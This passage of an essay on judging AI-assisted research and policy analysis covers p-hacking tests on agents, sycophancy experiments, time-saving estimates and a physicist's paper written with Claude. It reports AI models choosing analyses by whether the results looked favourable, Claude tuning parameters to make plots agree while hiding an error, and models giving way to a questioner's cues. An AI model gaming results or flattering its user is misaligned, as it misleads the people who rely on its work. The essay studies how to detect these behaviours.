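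Gunsilius and colleagues turn the repeat-run test into a correction. They reset the agent and rerun it on many random portions of the data. Then they compare how often the agent picks its original analysis overall with how often it does so on portions where that analysis looks favourable. A ratio of 1 between these rates means the results didn't affect the choice.

Suppose the ratio is 2 and the agent reports a p-value of 0.03. If there is no effect, a value that low turns up in 3% of datasets. But the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis in those datasets, so the value turns up in 6% of the analyses it chooses. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. It needs many runs, an agent that behaves consistently and a result with a p-value, so it won't work for most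 policy memos.

The ratios differed greatly between models. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used one specification throughout. On the immigration question, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. So a model's statement that it hasn't gone looking for results is weak evidence that it hasn't.

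A request for criticism can distort a conclusion as badly as a request for support. Balani and Panda gave a model written summaries of four sets of results, each with a known correct reading. In one, the effect was real. In another, the apparent effect came from a confounder, the length of the responses in the study. The other two showed no significant effect, one with plenty of data and one with too little to tell whether an effect existed. They gave the model each summary 30 times under each of four instructions, and another AI model judged whether each conclusion was wrong.

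| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | "Search for any positive signal" | "Be brutally critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% wrong | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An effect explained by a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, plenty of data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, too little data | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Under the harsh instruction, the model objected to the sample size or to results that looked too uniform, and concluded that a real effect was doubtful. Some of those objections might be reasonable in a referee's report, but they did not justify that conclusion.

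The 100% figure is stranger. The user had asked for positive signals, and the model mostly didn't claim any. But it then described the small study as good evidence of no effect, when 24 observations were too few to show whether there was one. This isn't sycophancy in the usual sense, because the user wanted the opposite result.

The confounder seems to have kept the model from making an error, perhaps because it was a definite reason to reject the finding. But there was only one summary of each type, so the 30 repetitions can't show whether the model would also avoid error on other confounded results. Balani and Panda also don't name the model they tested. Still, somebody who wants a check on an optimistic memo should ask the model what the evidence supports, because a demand for brutal criticism may produce a negative verdict whatever the evidence is.

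Most people don't push this hard. According to figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These aren't analytic tasks, but it is hard to prove a user wrong on either subject, as it is on many policy judgements.

### Combining findings from different sources

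The bus-pass decision needed facts from studies, facts about the town and a judgement that combined them. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, does something similar with scientific data. It runs for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and produces reports that give a source for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

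The experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature, but they could confirm only 57.9% of the statements that interpreted data analysis and literature together.

The sample of interpretive statements was small. The percentages imply that 11 of 19 were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. There is also no expert baseline, and interpretations in papers by human scientists might not be much more accurate.

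Kosmos's wrong interpretations may have come from wrong facts rather than poor weighing. If an interpretation rests on one data result and two claims from the literature, and errors are independent, all three will be right about 58% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.821). That is almost exactly the observed rate, although the choice of three facts is only an illustration. A reader who found a wrong interpretation would have to check the facts beneath it to learn whether they or the reasoning were wrong.

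One of Kosmos's successes contains a clear reasoning error. Researchers gave it unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had cooled into a protective, hibernation-like state. Kosmos correctly found that the biggest change was in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its figures almost matched the researchers' own. It argued that the cooled brains were recycling old nucleotides. It then went further than the researchers and ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new ones. The data couldn't support that conclusion, because the researchers had measured how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. A careful analyst would have said which measurement could settle the question. Kosmos dates from 2025, and a system built on current models might well do so.

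### Precedent against sympathy

Courts are a useful place to study weighing, because the law sets out in advance what should count. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case, varying which side the precedent favored and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it had a large effect on the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character.

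Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model followed precedent, and sympathy barely affected its decisions. They tried several prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

GPT-4o weighed the case better than the judges did by the law's standard. But someone who thinks judges should sometimes soften a rule to avoid an unjust result could reasonably prefer the judges. The experiment measures how much weight GPT-4o and the judges gave to precedent and sympathy, but it can't determine how much they should have given. GPT-4o is an old model, so current models may behave differently.

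The judges did not mention sympathy, which is a reason not to rely on anyone's stated reasons, whether a person's or a model's. The adviser could use the experiment's method and give a model her file twice, once with a moving letter from parents whose baby was born at the maternity unit and once without it, to see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, she will know that the letter affected the recommendation, but she will still have to decide whether it should have.

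## Speed, once checking is counted

The adviser said the AI did in an afternoon what took a consultant three weeks. But the afternoon was her working time, while the three weeks ran from hiring the consultant to receiving the memo, and the consultant may have worked on it for only four or five days. The afternoon also leaves out any checking done after she was happy with the memo. If the finance director then took a week to check the disputed savings, the authority waited about a week for a memo it could act on.

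Speed can be measured by three kinds of time. Generation time is how long the model runs, active time is how long people spend prompting, reading and correcting, and elapsed time runs from the request to a result that somebody will rely on. The most dramatic claims use generation time. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could do GDPval's tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that this comparison counts only the model's running time and the price of using it.

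The UK government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, eleven times as long as the tool had run. That is still much less than the weeks manual sorting would have taken. But if 22 hours is the experts' combined time, they had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. A partial check may be enough for sorting, where one misfiled response hardly matters, but one wrong figure in the adviser's memo could reverse the recommendation.

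### Trying once and redoing the failures

Suppose a professional lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. She always spends the model's running time, M, and her review time, R. With probability w the work is acceptable and she stops there. Otherwise, with probability 1 − w, she also spends H, the time the task takes by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues use this reasoning in the GDPval paper to get a simple rule:

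expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Take a task that needs 400 minutes by hand, 5 minutes of model time and 100 minutes of review:

- If 40% of the model's work is acceptable, the expected time is 5 + 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 345 minutes.
- If 80% is acceptable, it is 5 + 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 185 minutes.

Trying the model first saves the professional time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 26% here. The model works 80 times as fast as she does, but even if it never failed, the task would still take 105 minutes, just over a quarter of the original time. A model that answered instantly would save another 5 minutes, while halving the review time would save 50.

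The rule treats M as time lost. That matters little for a five-minute run, but it would matter for Mollick's research software, which took the model nine and a half hours. He could do other things while it ran, so his active time was much shorter than the elapsed time.

### What the rule gives for GDPval

On GDPval's 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task and reviewers took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's win rate for w and calculated how many times faster the work would go with the model than with the professional alone. A figure below 1 means that using the model makes the work slower.

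| Model | Win rate | Generation time only | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 was ninety times faster than experts, but once checking was counted, it saved about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it would have added an hour to the average task.

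The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds. She needs 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the others, retrying would be useless. Patwardhan and colleagues think their calculation overestimates the time needed, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. These improvements are plausible, but so are repeated failures on the same task, which would make the expected time longer.

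The choice of w matters more. Beating a professional is a stricter standard than most offices apply. At most 61% of GPT-5's work lost to the professional's, and raters judged about 29% of those losses unfit for use or worse, so at most 18% of all its work was unusable. Setting w to 82% cuts the expected time to about 185 minutes. GPT-5 therefore makes the professional 1.12 times as fast if she insists on work better than her own, but more than twice as fast if she accepts anything usable.

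Newer models give a larger speedup. If we use GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate of wins and ties as w, and assume a run still takes about five minutes, the average task takes 175 minutes, so the work goes 2.3 times as fast. Under this rule, no model can make the work go more than about 3.5 times as fast unless review also becomes quicker.

### Errors the reviewer misses

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every unacceptable result. In practice she accepts some work that is wrong, and the resulting cost comes later, perhaps out of someone else's budget.

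In the earlier example with w at 80%, the model saves 215 minutes per task. If the reviewer accepts a serious error in 4% of all tasks, and each error takes 40 hours to fix, this adds 0.04 × 2,400 = 96 minutes to the average task, raising it from 185 to 281. The model would still save time unless each missed error took more than about 90 hours to fix.

Careless review also inflates the measured speed-up. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes instead of 100 and accepts 95% of the work brings the expected time down to 45 minutes, almost nine times as fast as working by hand. Under the rule, both changes count as gains, even if she has only stopped noticing errors. Anyone who reports a large speed-up should therefore be able to say how many errors turned up afterwards.

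Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic mistakes. They also leave out some factors that would favour the model, such as the time a supervisor spends reviewing a professional's work and the chance that this work is unacceptable too. Under the rule, the professional also has to start again after a failure, although she could often repair the draft.

The review time is uncertain because it comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work and weren't responsible for the result. A grader can often tell which of two legal opinions is better without checking every citation, but a lawyer who signs an opinion might check them all.

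### Developers who felt faster

The rule predicts how long work should take, and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, timed programmers to measure how long it does take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

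The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

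Screen recordings partly explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the model, wait for it and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that they could work quickly without help. In the rule's terms, H was small and w was low. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

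The trial's measurement of AI's speed is now out of date, because the tools it tested are from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues also warned that the result might not apply to newer models or to smaller, less familiar projects. The trial's finding about perception is harder to dismiss, because a better model doesn't help its user judge how long the same task would have taken without it.

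### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR also considers the data unreliable.

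By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, even on half their tasks, so some of those most enthusiastic about AI refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

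For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, plus two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

The original trial had some of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The measured slowdown therefore may not apply to the rest of the developers' work. Held-back tasks don't explain the gap between how fast they thought they were and their measured speed, though, since the developers were asked about the tasks they had done in the study.

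Task times were also hard to measure in the follow-up. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some struggled to say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much faster.

### Two evidence reviews, timed by stage

A small British comparison is much closer to the adviser's work than programming is. In early 2024, two junior researchers with similar experience and the same briefing reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two tools for finding research papers.

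| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Combining the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI finished a first draft in 36% less time than the other researcher, but the saving fell to 23% once revisions were counted. Senior readers and the government departments that had ordered the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker. It was repetitive and stilted, and it tended to present each paper's findings in isolation. The other researcher had read the papers more closely and wrote a draft that connected them better. Revising the AI-assisted draft therefore used up part of the time saved on reading.

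Selection also took longer with AI, partly because the AI's judgements needed checking. In one case, Claude said that a study didn't cover the UK, when a footnote showed that it did. The researcher without AI chose quickly, having already looked closely at the papers while searching for them.

The finished reviews were similar in quality and agreed on two of their three conclusions, but they shared only four papers, out of 20 in one and 22 in the other. Each review had only one researcher, so some of the differences in time and content could be due to the researchers themselves. The readers also knew which draft involved AI, and several were more suspicious of it, which could have led them to ask for more changes. The hours include only the researchers' time, not the time senior staff spent reading the drafts.

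Current models would almost certainly do better at every stage, because Claude 2 is now about three years old and the researcher had to move work between four separate tools. But the measured saving will still depend on which stages are timed. Someone who timed only the analysis would have reported a saving of 56%.

### Savings inside the conversation

Anthropic's best-known estimate of the time AI saves excludes any checking done after the conversation ends. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would take a professional without AI and how long they had taken with it. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%.

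The time savings varied widely. Claude estimated them at about 95% for compiling information from reports, but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts can already do quickly. The time needed to develop a school curriculum supposedly fell from four and a half hours to 11 minutes.

Tamkin and McCrory say they can't count the time people spend outside the conversation checking or refining the work, which could erase the time saved. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking the result against the sources, the total is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. With 72 minutes of checking, the task takes the full 90 minutes again.

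Claude's estimates of the time without AI are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates (1 would be a perfect correlation). Claude had only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the project. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 56% to below zero, though many of them used older models.

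METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January. It estimated that seven METR staff members finished their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without the agent. It measured active time by counting each ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing to the total. METR treats the results as a soft upper limit on the real gain, and the staff members' own estimates were lower.

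### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate the benefit, because when AI makes work faster, people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's sessions, one person would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled tasks without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time AI had supposedly saved him. A polished internal tool might take a programmer two days to build by hand, but if nobody would have spent two days on it, AI hasn't saved that time.

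The overall gain also depends on how much of the working day is sped up. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times her usual speed and four hours in meetings at the usual speed, she does 20 hours' work in eight, so she is 2.5 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's estimate and found that a fivefold speed-up on the affected tasks implied a rise in total output of only around 17%. METR thought even this was probably too high, because people choose to give Claude the jobs it is good at.

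Workers seem to recognise some of the difference. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more pessimistic. The survey relied on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

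The newest figures suggest a large effect at the companies that build the models. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Developers can write more code without finishing their work faster. In the 2025 trial, they produced 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, and still took longer. But extra code on that scale would explain only a small part of an eightfold increase.

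## What the person contributes by prompting and correcting

To judge what a person contributed, a reader needs to know what she told the model and what she had to know to say it. The time she spent with the model doesn't show this. The adviser could have typed her three corrections in five minutes, but without the last one the memo would have recommended an arrangement that the ambulance service had already refused. Someone else could spend an afternoon typing "make it better" and add nothing the model didn't already have.

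### Five ways to help a model

| What the person does | Example from the maternity memo | Could a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies the task | "Two pages for the board, with one recommendation" | Often, though choosing the right question can take an expert |
| Encourages | "Make it better" | Yes |
| Asks for a check | "Check every figure against the file" | Yes, unless the check itself is specialised |
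| Hints where the error lies | "Look again at the savings" | Rarely, because she has to suspect the error first |
| Supplies the answer | "The ambulance service has already refused" | Only if she happens to know it or can look it up |

People mostly specify the task before they start steering the model, and the specification can contain a lot of expertise. For example, when Claude Code updated Hall's voting study, Hall's prompt already listed the data and eight earlier papers.

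A person who encourages the model conveys only that they want more. If they ask it to check its work, it still has to find the error and recognise it as one. A hint narrows the search. For example, if one of a memo's 40 claims is wrong, "look again at the savings" might leave three to examine. If the person supplies the answer, the model only has to rewrite the passage.

"Are you sure about the savings?" is a request for a check if the adviser asks a similar question about every section, but a hint if she asks only about the section with the mistake. A reader of the transcript can't tell which it was without knowing what she believed when she typed it.

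There is little research on which kinds of help work best. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026) reports no known earlier systematic study of how people and AI should interact in theoretical physics. But the field does have an unusually detailed account of one person steering one model.

### One physics paper, 110 drafts

In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, tried to coach Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation without touching a file himself. His account, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), appeared on Anthropic's website in March.

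The calculation concerns the debris from a collision between an electron and a positron. Physicists describe the debris's shape with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 when everything flies apart along one line and 1 when the debris spreads evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most 3/4, when they leave with equal energies at 120 degrees to one another. The simplest approximation allows only three particles, so its predicted distribution drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation allows a fourth particle, but its prediction grows without limit as the C-parameter approaches 3/4 from above. Schwartz wanted to fix this prediction by resummation, which adds up the largest terms from every order of the approximation.

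He chose this problem because it would suit a second-year graduate student. The methods existed, the goal was clear, and he was confident that he could do the calculation himself. All the leading models failed when he first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt that listed the derivation, comparisons, numerical checks and final plot to include.

Schwartz then limited himself to giving Claude Code text prompts, which could include work by other AI models but not his own calculations. He had Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each write a plan, merged the plans, and had Claude divide the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude skipped half of the 14 tasks in the first stage until Schwartz pointed this out. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written 20 pages.

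Schwartz's draft of December 22, 2025, which lists Claude as co-author, looked professional, and its plots matched his expectations. When he read it carefully, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. For one plot, he had asked for a band showing how far the prediction moves when a physicist varies certain choices in the calculation. Claude had decided that one kind of variation was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.

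For a couple of days, Claude kept finding mistakes when asked to look for them. Then it stopped finding any, although the paper's central formula, which splits the calculation into parts, was still wrong. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first either, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem.

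He corrected Claude in two short sentences, saying "Your collinear sector is wrong" and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so, repaired the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

Very few people would have known to write that prompt. It was more than a hint, because it identified the faulty part and the kind of replacement needed. Schwartz didn't supply the new function, so Claude still had to work it out.

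Other checks took less of Schwartz's time but still depended on his training. Claude needed him to tell it which cross-checks are standard in the field, and each one exposed errors in its results. He thinks a student who didn't know how to do a check might take two weeks over it, while Claude took about five minutes. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but all three missed terms in a few places.

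The abstract of the published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), highlights new functions for jets and for low-energy radiation, and the finding that this radiation affects C quadratically. Two of these results depended on Schwartz's corrections. The new jet function came from the two-sentence correction. An earlier draft had asserted without derivation that the radiation's effect was linear, and Claude found the quadratic form only after Schwartz became suspicious and had it start again. The abstract also credits Claude with all the calculations, although Schwartz says GPT solved the hardest integral.

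### His estimate of the time saved

The project took two weeks and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He counts 270 sessions and 51,248 messages. That is about one message for every four seconds he spent, so most must have been automatic exchanges between the model and its tools.

He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone and without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. He concludes that Claude made his research ten times as fast. Three to five months is 6.5 to 11 times as long as two weeks, so tenfold is near the top of his range. It is also a guess about work he never did by hand, like the estimates of the programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But he is less likely than they were to have imagined the speedup, because the gap between two weeks and several months is much larger than a gap of 20%.

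No published correction to the paper had been found by early December 2026. Schwartz says physicists are using the result and that a follow-up project will compare it with experimental data, which would be a much better test. The January version has a gap in one proof. Showing that three particles can't exceed 3/4 requires finding the largest value of a fraction, but the paper finds only where the numerator is largest. The denominator is also largest there, so the step doesn't prove the claim. The answer is correct, and physicists had known it for decades. But a faulty step that leads to a familiar answer is easy to miss, even for someone checking everything, so the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that the rest of the paper is correct.

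Schwartz has also worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer. He was a contractor on a later economics project, according to the disclosure in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026). His account of the physics paper is frank about Claude's faults, so any bias is more likely to affect the tenfold estimate than the description of what went wrong.

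### The horse that read its questioner

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed slightly as Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the correct number, and he stopped when he saw them relax.

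A model with no knowledge of physics could appear in a transcript to correct its own mistakes after a little prompting, if it picked up on a questioner's cues as well as Clever Hans did. For example, a physicist might ask it whether some quantity should rise or fall. If its guess is wrong, she asks, "Are you sure?" and it changes its answer. If the guess is right, she moves on. Its first answers are right half the time and its final answers are always right, although she never tells it an answer. With four possible answers, it would need at most three challenges.

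Schwartz saw some of this behaviour. When he pressed Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, even if it couldn't justify that answer.

Reading his reactions can't explain the whole paper, because that stops working when there are too many possible answers. He told Claude to derive a new jet function, and his reactions could not have revealed the function. They could help with smaller choices, such as whether an effect is linear or quadratic, or whether a factor of 2 is missing.

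The adviser has more reason to worry than the physicist. Her memo contains a lot of analysis, but it can only recommend keeping the unit open, closing it or finding a compromise. If she objects to every draft that recommends closure and accepts the first one that doesn't, the model can arrive at her view without any judgement about maternity care. Its reasons may still be good, but she can't count its agreement as a second opinion.

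Challenging sound steps as often as faulty ones, in the same words, can show whether a model is following the evidence or the questioner. An expert picks ten sound steps and ten faulty ones from finished work. A colleague who doesn't know which are which then asks the model to check each step again, using a fresh copy of the session every time so that one challenge can't affect the next. The results below are invented.

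| Model | Faulty steps it corrects | Sound steps it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to every challenge, with the right answer easy to guess | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Looks for an error and reports what it finds | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Defends everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Somebody who challenged only the faulty steps would prefer the model that gives way, because it corrected all ten.

The test still needs an expert to pick the steps, and ten of each give only a rough estimate of the rate. The adviser can run a simpler version during ordinary work. When she questions a passage she doubts, she can also question one she has already checked against the file. If the model changes both, she should give little weight to either change.

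### Six days without an expert

Schwartz's case doesn't show how far Claude would have got without him, except that a single prompt failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much better chance to work alone. They set an agent to answer the central research question from each of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have looked up or memorised the findings. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

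One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the data it was set up for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
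|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and thought their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

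The agents then gave up on these hypotheses too soon, usually after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for would work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

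Kirgis and colleagues identify five failings in the agents: they judged poorly what was good enough to publish, responded uncreatively to problems in the research design, were slow to abandon a failing approach, used time and money poorly, and tended to forget instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents received regular requests to check their work. A second AI agent reviewed each draft on a conference form, and the main agent could also send drafts to outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Schwartz, by contrast, had picked out the central formula and had Claude replace it.

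The agents also got some help that a non-expert could have given, but their papers still fell short. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software fault, gave both agents an extra 24 hours because their drafts weren't good enough, and asked them to rewrite the papers to be easier to read.

Repeated attempts without a person can work when it is easy to tell whether the result has improved. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) describes a mathematical problem in which a higher bound is better. The best single-prompt result was about 2.5, after 43 minutes. An automated loop that kept the model working raised the bound to about 2.67 in just over six hours. In a comparison based on an earlier stage of the project, the model did as well as the first-year PhD student who had joined the project. The model could tell which bound was better without a person's help, but the agents in the shadow evaluations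 had no such number to aim for.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. They might have marked down an approach because it wasn't theirs. The study also didn't give a human researcher the same question and six days, so it has no expert baseline. The AI reviewer's rejections offer some independent support for the verdict, but it was given no good papers, so it may reject everything.

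Even blinded reviews of AI papers are unreliable. When NeurIPS, the conference in question, reviewed the same papers twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident experts aren't near the borderline, and the specific complaints, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, don't depend on which method a reviewer prefers.

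Kirgis and colleagues also reran the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. This agent found real data, while the first had mostly used artificial shifts, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made no novel contribution. So the failure wasn't limited to one model or one piece of software. Two questions are far too few to tell how often an agent would succeed on others.

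### Nineteen hours in conversation

A larger but less direct comparison comes from ordinary use of Claude. In January, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The data are from November 2025, when most users had Claude Sonnet 4.5. Through the API, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, compared with about 19 hours in conversation.

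Steering could explain some of this difference. A person in a conversation can split a long task into smaller ones, check each result and correct the model before it builds on a mistake. Schwartz did this with his 102 tasks.

But users also choose which tasks to give the model, as Anthropic points out. Suppose the model can finish 80% of one type of 19-hour task and 10% of another. A company that gives it equal numbers of both will see 45% succeed. Chat users who have learned to avoid the harder type, and give it nine easier tasks for every harder one, will see 73% succeed, even if they never correct the model.

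The measurements are also rough, because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. It might well have counted the adviser's session as a success even if the memo contained a fourth error, since she was happy with the memo and nothing in the conversation would reveal the mistake. To isolate the effect of steering, researchers would have to give people the same tasks and randomly choose who is allowed to correct the model.

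### What newer models have changed

On well-defined calculations, the newest models need much less correction than Schwartz's did. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics without human hints. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, each from a single prompt and at an average cost of less than $3, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). This suggests that Schwartz would now spend far less time correcting missing terms and wrong factors. It doesn't prove that one prompt would produce his paper, since his problem would have taken him months.

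The scoring also happened to test whether Astra would defend correct work when a question implied it was wrong. At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and in all but one case it was right. A model that deferred to its questioner would have found an error in its own work, because the question assumed there was one. Astra had made only one actual mistake, which is too few to test whether it admits its errors.

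Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty solutions. He told Kagan-Kans that he now gives Astra one of his old papers every day and that it raises issues with nearly all of them. Most of the papers may contain errors, or the model may always report something when asked to look. He could find out by including a few papers that other physicists have checked line by line.

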